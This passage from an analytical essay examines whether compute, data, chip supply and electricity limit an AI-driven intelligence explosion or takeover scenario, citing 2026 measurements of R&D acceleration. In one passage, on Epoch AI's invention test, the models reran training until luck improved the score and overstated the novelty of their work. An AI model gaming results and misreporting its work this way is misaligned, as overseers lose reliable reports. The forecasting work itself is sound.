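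The field's history offers firmer evidence. The production function is symmetrical, so if fixed compute limits what more labour can achieve, fixed labour must limit what more compute can achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, which is more than a five-millionfold increase over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. If experimental compute grew as much, the research workforce grew a thousandfold, and the two inputs mattered equally at the start, then with ρ at −0.4 compute's share of research spending should have fallen to about 3%, because labour would have become so scarce by comparison. In reality, developers spend more on compute than on researchers and keep asking for more.

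So either σ is much closer to 1 than the factory figure, or the formula uses the wrong input. If the input is wrong, the sceptics could still be right. As frontier models grow, useful tests may have to grow with them. The relevant input would then be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, which has not risen a millionfold and may not have risen at all.

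Forethought responds to this version too, and points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But a more efficient algorithm also raises the capability of the frontier model, and a test at that model's scale still takes as many chips as before. Forethought then argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed over the past decade, when training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips.

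This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the workforce was growing at the same time. If labour grows tenfold and the number of large experiments stays the same, research still speeds up 2.4-fold at ρ = −0.4. The record is consistent with a bottleneck that has been tightening but has not yet stopped research. A further thousandfold rise in labour would be a much harsher test.

### Four companies, two answers

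Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, for a total of 27 company-years. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute that gets the research done. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1. A much larger increase in compute per employee would mean a higher σ, and almost no change would mean a σ near zero.

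They ran the calculation twice, first with raw research compute as the input and then with the number of experiments the size of a frontier training run:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

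The two columns lead to opposite conclusions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which makes the inputs look like easy substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a single full-size experiment rose faster than wages did. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people, which makes labour and experiments look inseparable. (A negative σ is impossible in the theory, and Whitfill and Wu treat −0.10 as indistinguishable from zero.)

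If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up research. Whitfill and Wu show that for any σ below 1, explosive growth on fixed hardware requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Under that condition, a human team of constant size could also produce explosive growth, which they consider fairly implausible.

They describe the results as qualitatively similar across their checks, although the 0.89 in the last row is below 1 and the main estimate is above it. This difference matters less for a takeover scenario than it might seem, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times the present speed, and other limits would probably take effect first.

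The data are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and they inferred many wages from job postings and salary websites.

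Later work casts doubt on the ratio itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's final training runs at 9.6% of its research and development compute spending in 2024, so everything else cost about nine times as much as the final runs, not a third as much. The method uses only changes within each company, so a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the results. But the ratio can change quickly. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If similar swings happened earlier, neither column is reliable.

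### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Which column to use depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model, so better accounts would not settle it. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a company that can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of the full size, and can therefore run a thousand useful experiments with the computing power of one full-size test. A fixed advantage of this kind would leave σ unchanged. But if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating, researchers could keep running more useful experiments without new chips.

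The work of Gundlach and colleagues shows why extrapolation is difficult. To explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, they trained a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They then swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. If a large number of AI researchers found hundreds of small improvements, the combined gain might likewise be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

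Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they compared the designs at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as the models grew. It was 29-fold at a stricter accuracy target, and they extrapolated that an early form of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2023 computing budgets. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose value depends on size. At budgets a million times smaller, the total may be only about 20-fold.

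These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and frontier models have vastly more. The result is sensitive to how the LSTM would have scaled, and the experiments did not test changes in training data. The direction of the finding still looks solid, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales.

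A great idea may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the tests that automated researchers have enough computing power to run. Josephson (2025) raises this problem for fast-takeoff scenarios in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* In Josephson's results, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with a series of tiny models. Plotting results at several small sizes can show which design improves faster with size, so researchers may spot a promising idea that looks mediocre at any single size. But small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small models to work out how developers should divide computing power between model size and training data. Their answer was wrong, partly because the models were too small. Larger experiments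 produced a corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, two years later. AI systems might avoid that particular mistake, but they would still be extrapolating across similar gaps in model size.

An example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how far scale dependence could go in principle. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (T). Suppose instead that it is min(A, T) × T, where min means the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the computing power to use the better algorithm. If it then doubles T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. Under this rule, automated research could produce better algorithms that would not raise capability until the company had more training compute.

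Nothing suggests that real progress follows such a strict rule. As the last section noted, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have them. Academic groups with few chips already look for ways to get more out of small training runs, and AI researchers on a fixed budget could do so full-time.

A leading company whose stock of chips stopped growing would still have enormous data centres. If its AI researchers found a successor to the Transformer, they would immediately get whatever gain it offered at that scale. They would lose the steady gain from running an existing design on ever larger machines. A series of modern Transformers trained with more compute each year appears to gain 63% in efficiency annually when measured against the LSTM, but nothing after an initial factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Progress on fixed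 hardware would therefore depend more on finding new designs as important as the Transformer, and the period from 2012 to 2023 produced one such design.

### Training time and data

A company with enough chips can still be short of time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months, a limit developers would reach around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more or faster chips to keep up the pace.

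During an intelligence explosion, the best length for a training run would shrink, because faster progress makes a half-finished model obsolete sooner. On the same chips, a one-month run uses only a ninth as much computing power as a nine-month run, so the company needs a ninefold gain in efficiency to match the model it could have trained in nine months. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms can supply that gain, but the company then has less left over for making the model more capable. In a scenario with a new generation of models every month, this loss recurs in every generation.

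Data could limit progress too, although researchers disagree about how it interacts with algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anson Ho and colleagues hold that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so better research relieves the shortage. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as filtering bad text out of the training set or writing better exercises for post-training. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the creators of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain.

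If Millidge is right, much depends on whether AI systems can make the data. Filtering probably gives a single boost, since nobody can remove the same bad text twice. Exercises for post-training are more promising, because AI systems can write coding and mathematics problems and check the answers by program. But this uses inference compute, so a shortage of data partly becomes more demand for the same chips. When the answer has to come from the outside world, as in a medical trial or a year of running a business, more chips don't help and researchers have to wait.

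### How developers divide their chips

The pattern at OpenAI, where most research compute goes to things other than final training runs, also appears at much smaller companies. Denain and Wu used documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange:

| Company | Research and development compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
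| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares for final runs are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour. The shares also measure spending rather than the number of operations the chips performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail and have to be debugged, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. An AI system that kept those chips busy could get more research out of the same hardware, but only until the chips were in constant use.

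Developers who can use their compute as they like evidently find experiments valuable. This supports the sceptics' premise, but it doesn't establish σ, because a company would also buy many experiments if they were a cheap substitute for researchers.

In an emergency, a company could get more research compute by reallocating its chips, but not nearly enough to match a workforce that grows by factors of hundreds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. If Anthropic had moved all its customers' chips to research, it would have had about two thirds more research compute but no revenue from its models. Cancelling OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have freed only about a tenth of its research compute.

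Automated researchers run on some of the same chips that experiments need, so a company would stop adding copies once another experiment was a better use of those chips. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding 100-fold, which shows that in early 2026 it considered AI thinking a very good use of chips. The company has not published the share itself, which may still be small if it started near zero.

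### An experiment to measure σ

An experiment could measure σ directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, note that it would be expensive, and propose AI agents as cheaper substitutes for the human staff. An even cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

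Researchers would struggle to distinguish the cases that matter using the survey, because managers can't guess precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling the labour speeds up research by 33% if ρ is −1, by 38% if it is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0. With 100 times the labour, research speeds up by factors of about 2, 4 and 10, and even a crude experiment could detect those differences. A developer can run such an experiment by starting 100 times as many copies of an agent, although nobody could hire 100 times as many human experts for a trial. Trammell's proposed test of ever larger groups of agents would distinguish the cases if the experimenters also varied how much computing power each group received for its trial runs.

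Such a test would probably use small models, so it would not show whether the winning ideas also work in large ones. Frontier developers could study that using their existing records of past projects. They could show AI systems only the early, small-scale results, ask them to pick the ideas that later worked in large models, and compare their choices with those of human researchers. The projects would have to be unpublished, since a system that had read about the outcome could recall it instead of predicting it. If newer systems needed steadily smaller experiments to choose well, a fixed stock of chips would be a much weaker safeguard than the factory estimate implies.

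## What the measurements of 2026 show

Without such experiments, the best evidence about bottlenecks is how fast frontier models have improved. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published a study of Anthropic's internal records, and within a month OpenAI and Anthropic had both released measurements that AI companies normally keep secret. Progress was clearly faster in 2026 than before, but it is much less clear why.

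### How to read a reported speed-up

Reported speed-ups tend to be larger when they measure the work that goes into research than when they measure the models that come out of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count measures only quantity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

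Staff surveys are weak evidence too. Anthropic relied on one in February 2026 to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. It added that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Measuring the models avoids these problems, but other changes at a company can also speed up progress. If its models improve twice as fast while its training compute also grows twice as fast, the extra compute may explain the whole speedup. Rapid hiring may explain it too. Any speedup that remains after correcting for compute and staff may be due to AI or to a good human idea.

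### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to answer these questions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic invited them, and they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it does accept free use of their models.

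METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

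The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that reading hard to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and the lower figure more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores the misleading ones. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so 1.9 is best treated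 as an estimate for one company on one index.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the share is 80%, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so it alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

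Software must have sped up by more than that, because some AI progress comes from additional chips. Davidson and Houlden assumed in their forecast that computing power supplied half of it. If chips still contribute the same amount, software's contribution has risen from 0.5 to 1.4, a 2.8-fold increase, and AI accounts for an increase of about 2.4-fold. With the all-developer figure, software's contribution has risen only 1.8-fold.

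METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for a takeover scenario and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz notes. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

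The redacted evidence was inconclusive. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR derived 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

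### The fall in pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, does not have this problem. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use the measure for shared safety standards.

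On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

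The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had lowered it by 0.08, a drop that takes about six months at the 2026 pace. So the recent fall is extraordinary compared with the years just before it, but less so compared with the start of the series.

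Some doubts concern the measurement itself. Mowshowitz reports that the sample of text is small, that Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer change is a poor explanation for a break that came in 2026. Newer models may also train more on code, and so predict code better without being better in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with freely downloadable weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the choice of text hardly affected the results. This is reassuring, but the 19 included none of OpenAI's closed models.

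On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with that company's loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Comparing the two companies' loss levels would mean little because their tokenizers and training data differ. But since both companies' curves dropped recently, OpenAI's drop is less likely to be a quirk of its test sample.

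### Rival explanations

If the fall is real, AI may have caused it by making discoveries or by speeding up the people who make them. Alternatively, human ideas may have piled up while OpenAI concentrated on post-training, and then gone into new models all at once. The company may also simply have returned to bigger training runs after a pause. Each explanation leads to a different forecast:

| Explanation | For | Against | What should happen next |
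|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made advances | Agents took over much of the work as progress sped up; METR's guess of 80% at Anthropic | Models tested in 2026 were poor at inventing methods; Pachocki expects a burst of pretraining advances in 2027 at the earliest | Each generation arrives faster than the last |
| Delayed human research | OpenAI's loss stood almost still for nearly three years | It does not explain why Anthropic sped up in the same year | The fall slows once the stored ideas run out |
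| Catch-up in training scale | GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's; GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 | Compute growth does not explain Anthropic's acceleration | The fall slows once run sizes are back on trend |

OpenAI had already reached GPT-5.5's level of loss with GPT-4.5, a very large model for its time. The first part of the 2026 decline therefore only returned to that earlier level. The later models are stronger evidence of something new because their loss was well below it.

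Scale is a weaker explanation at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some models may have taken more, and one unusually large model can produce a jump that the next ones do not repeat.

The explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, a developer would have to publish the computing power used for each point on its curve, which would show how far loss fell at a constant compute budget. It would also have to report whether a person or a model first proposed each major improvement, and when. An idea from 2024 that went into a 2026 model belongs to the backlog, even if an agent wrote all the code for it.

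### Why the measures disagree

A sevenfold faster fall in loss is consistent with a 1.9-fold faster rise in benchmark scores. The two measures cover different parts of training, and a large percentage increase in the rate of progress need not add much to the total if progress had almost stalled.

Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error practice in post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

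Ivanov estimates that about 52% of the progress at the open-weight frontier (with an interval from 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. In a regression that predicts each open-weight model's capability score from its loss and release date, scores rise by 6.9 points a year even when loss stays the same. The open-weight frontier gained 13.3 points a year in total. Frontier companies may divide their efforts differently.

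When a developer shifts effort from one stage of training to the other, the first measure can stall while the second speeds up, even if the overall pace of research has not changed. Benchmarks have shown a similar pattern. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Three of its four measures sped up, but the fourth did not, possibly because developers had not been training for that kind of task. It was a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

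Another measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that progress remained rapid but was getting harder to measure. The original version of the horizon had doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmarks with data on real work inside two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths inferred from the models' benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those Google measured. The two kinds of horizon could differ this much and still grow at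 the same rate, but Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. If this is correct, a doubled pace on benchmarks overstates how quickly models are becoming useful as researchers.

### Fast engineering, weak invention

In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The experiment tested the ability to invent new training techniques, which the software loop ultimately needs.

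Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the novelty of their work.

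Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly recreating the known method without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

This test is demanding because human researchers try many things that never work, and Epoch AI picked one that did. A company could also run the task a thousand times and keep the best result, which would take three million chip-hours, or 30 hours on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Computing power would therefore not be the obstacle for an invention of this size. The company would still have to pick out a real advance from hundreds of lucky runs with misleading write-ups, although repeating the best runs on fresh data would expose many of the false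 ones.

Two other tests had similar results. In a July 2026 experiment cited by Salvaggio, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The samples are small, but the agreement between three groups using different tasks is more convincing than any one result would be.

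The contrast probably exists because coding immediately provides the signal that Salvaggio asks for. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and even then experts can disagree. People therefore still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes.

AI can speed up research substantially even if it is weak at invention. Suppose a research project takes three months, two for engineering and one for choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering four times as fast, the project takes a month and a half, so research moves twice as fast without any improvement in judgment. But even if engineering took no time, the pace would only triple. Faster engineering may raise this limit somewhat, because a team that can try ten ideas in a week does not need to choose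 so carefully.

### Bottlenecks so far

No shortage of any input has yet stopped research from speeding up. Faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so its researchers evidently got more out of the chips they had. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which extra research labour is useless without more full-size experiments. Compute could still be a major constraint, because developers kept adding chips throughout 2026 and so nobody has observed automated research on a fixed stock. The 2.8-fold increase in the pace of software progress is also well below the 5.7-fold ceiling that the factory estimate of σ implies with equal weights.

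The doubling is also too small and too recent to show whether the feedback loop sustains itself. If AI raises the pace of progress until algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, the next doubling takes 5.6 months in the growth model's explosive case (r = 1.2) and 6.4 months in its fading case (r = 0.8). After a year, efficiency has doubled about 2.1 times in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to distinguish the two cases. The published figures also do not show whether each new point on the capability index adds the 15% to research effort that the loop would need.

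CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, warned that new data might not settle the dispute, because people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works. The 2026 figures bear this out. Someone who thinks engineering was the slow part of research can read a doubled pace as most of the gain that AI will ever bring without better judgment, while someone who expects judgment to improve next will see it as an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

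More time would help, provided evaluators also keep measuring the inputs. The fourth doubling, about a year and a half after the jump, takes 4.9 months in the explosive case and 7.4 in the fading case, a gap that even rough measurements might detect. The comparison would be less clear in practice, because the model assumes full automation and no new chips. If the pace rises again with each generation of models while compute and staff grow no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop. If it settles at twice the old rate, that would suggest a one-time saving in engineering. If it falls back, that would suggest a backlog of ideas or a catch-up in scale.

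## How fast money, chips and electricity can be added

Developers kept adding chips throughout 2026, so any forecast of AI progress depends partly on a forecast of the chip supply. Some takeover scenarios include a step that needs chips nobody has made yet, so they would take at least as long as making, installing and powering those chips.

### How much hardware arrives in time

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. According to a more recent figure from Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older figure covers the total stock and the newer one only the additions to it, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

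| Length of scenario | Hardware growth if it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.02-fold | 1.02-fold |
| 1 month | 1.10-fold | 1.08-fold |
| 3 months | 1.35-fold | 1.26-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 6.3-fold |

Readers can check a scenario by dividing its claimed gain by the hardware growth over the same period. The rest must come from better software or from chips taken over from other users. In the 80,000 Hours example, the digital workforce grows 27-fold in a year, from 10 million to 270 million. New hardware could supply a factor of about 3, and software would have to supply the remaining factor of 8 to 11. If the same growth happened in three months, software would have to supply a factor of at least 20.

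A takeoff that lasts weeks therefore has to run almost entirely on chips that are already installed, and new chip factories can't contribute to it.

The installed chips could already support a very large AI workforce. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives one estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Even at the faster rate, capacity would grow by less than 50% in three months.

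A single company can increase its computing power much faster than the world's stock of chips grows by taking over chips from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had taken over everyone else's chips, its computing power could have grown seven- to tenfold without any new chips. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in 2026, when it agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, so this contract may have increased its computing power by more than a quarter.

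### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading American designers of AI chips. Chip design is done on computers, so AI systems could speed it up a great deal. The remaining steps in making chips involve physical machines, and very few companies can carry them out.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It builds about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks's notes on an interview with the industry analyst Dylan Patel. Each gigawatt of AI chips requires 3.5 machines, according to the same notes, so the 70 machines built in a year would support about 20 gigawatts if they made nothing else.

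Factories then use these machines to make logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC, in Taiwan, has most of the world's capacity for the most advanced ones. A silicon wafer spends months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity. TSMC also largely controls the next step, advanced packaging, which joins the logic and memory.

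The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install finished hardware after receiving it as of May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. The data centre has to be ready before installation, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation.

The main bottleneck in chip production has changed repeatedly. Packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Packaging has meanwhile become easier to get. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) cites a projection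 that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% of demand to 10% during 2026.

Logic chips were easier to obtain because the same factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, and AI companies could outbid those customers. The four designers took only about 11% of the most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025. But logic is likely to become scarcer too as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes. Patel expects lithography machines to be the limit from 2028 to 2030.

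Money alone could not have removed these shortages quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the cost of the four designers' components at about $53 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts $156.1 billion of investment by a handful of technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. Buyers could have paid far more for memory, but the factories to make more of it did not exist. Suppliers do eventually respond to high prices, but the response took a year or more for packaging and will probably take longer for memory.

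AI systems might shorten these delays. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for a chip-driven feedback loop stronger than for the software loop. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold and the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold, so each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power. Most estimates of the equivalent return to research on algorithms are between 1 and 2. But the gains in chips took 40 years of building and testing. A new design would still take months to fabricate, package and install if existing factories could make it, and years if it needed new factories.

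### Electricity and local opposition

The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. Growth has since become slightly faster. According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing power has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more computation per watt.

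The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth overall. Its *World Energy Outlook* projects that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 2025 figure, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase (reported in Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The IEA names delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment as the main limits. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

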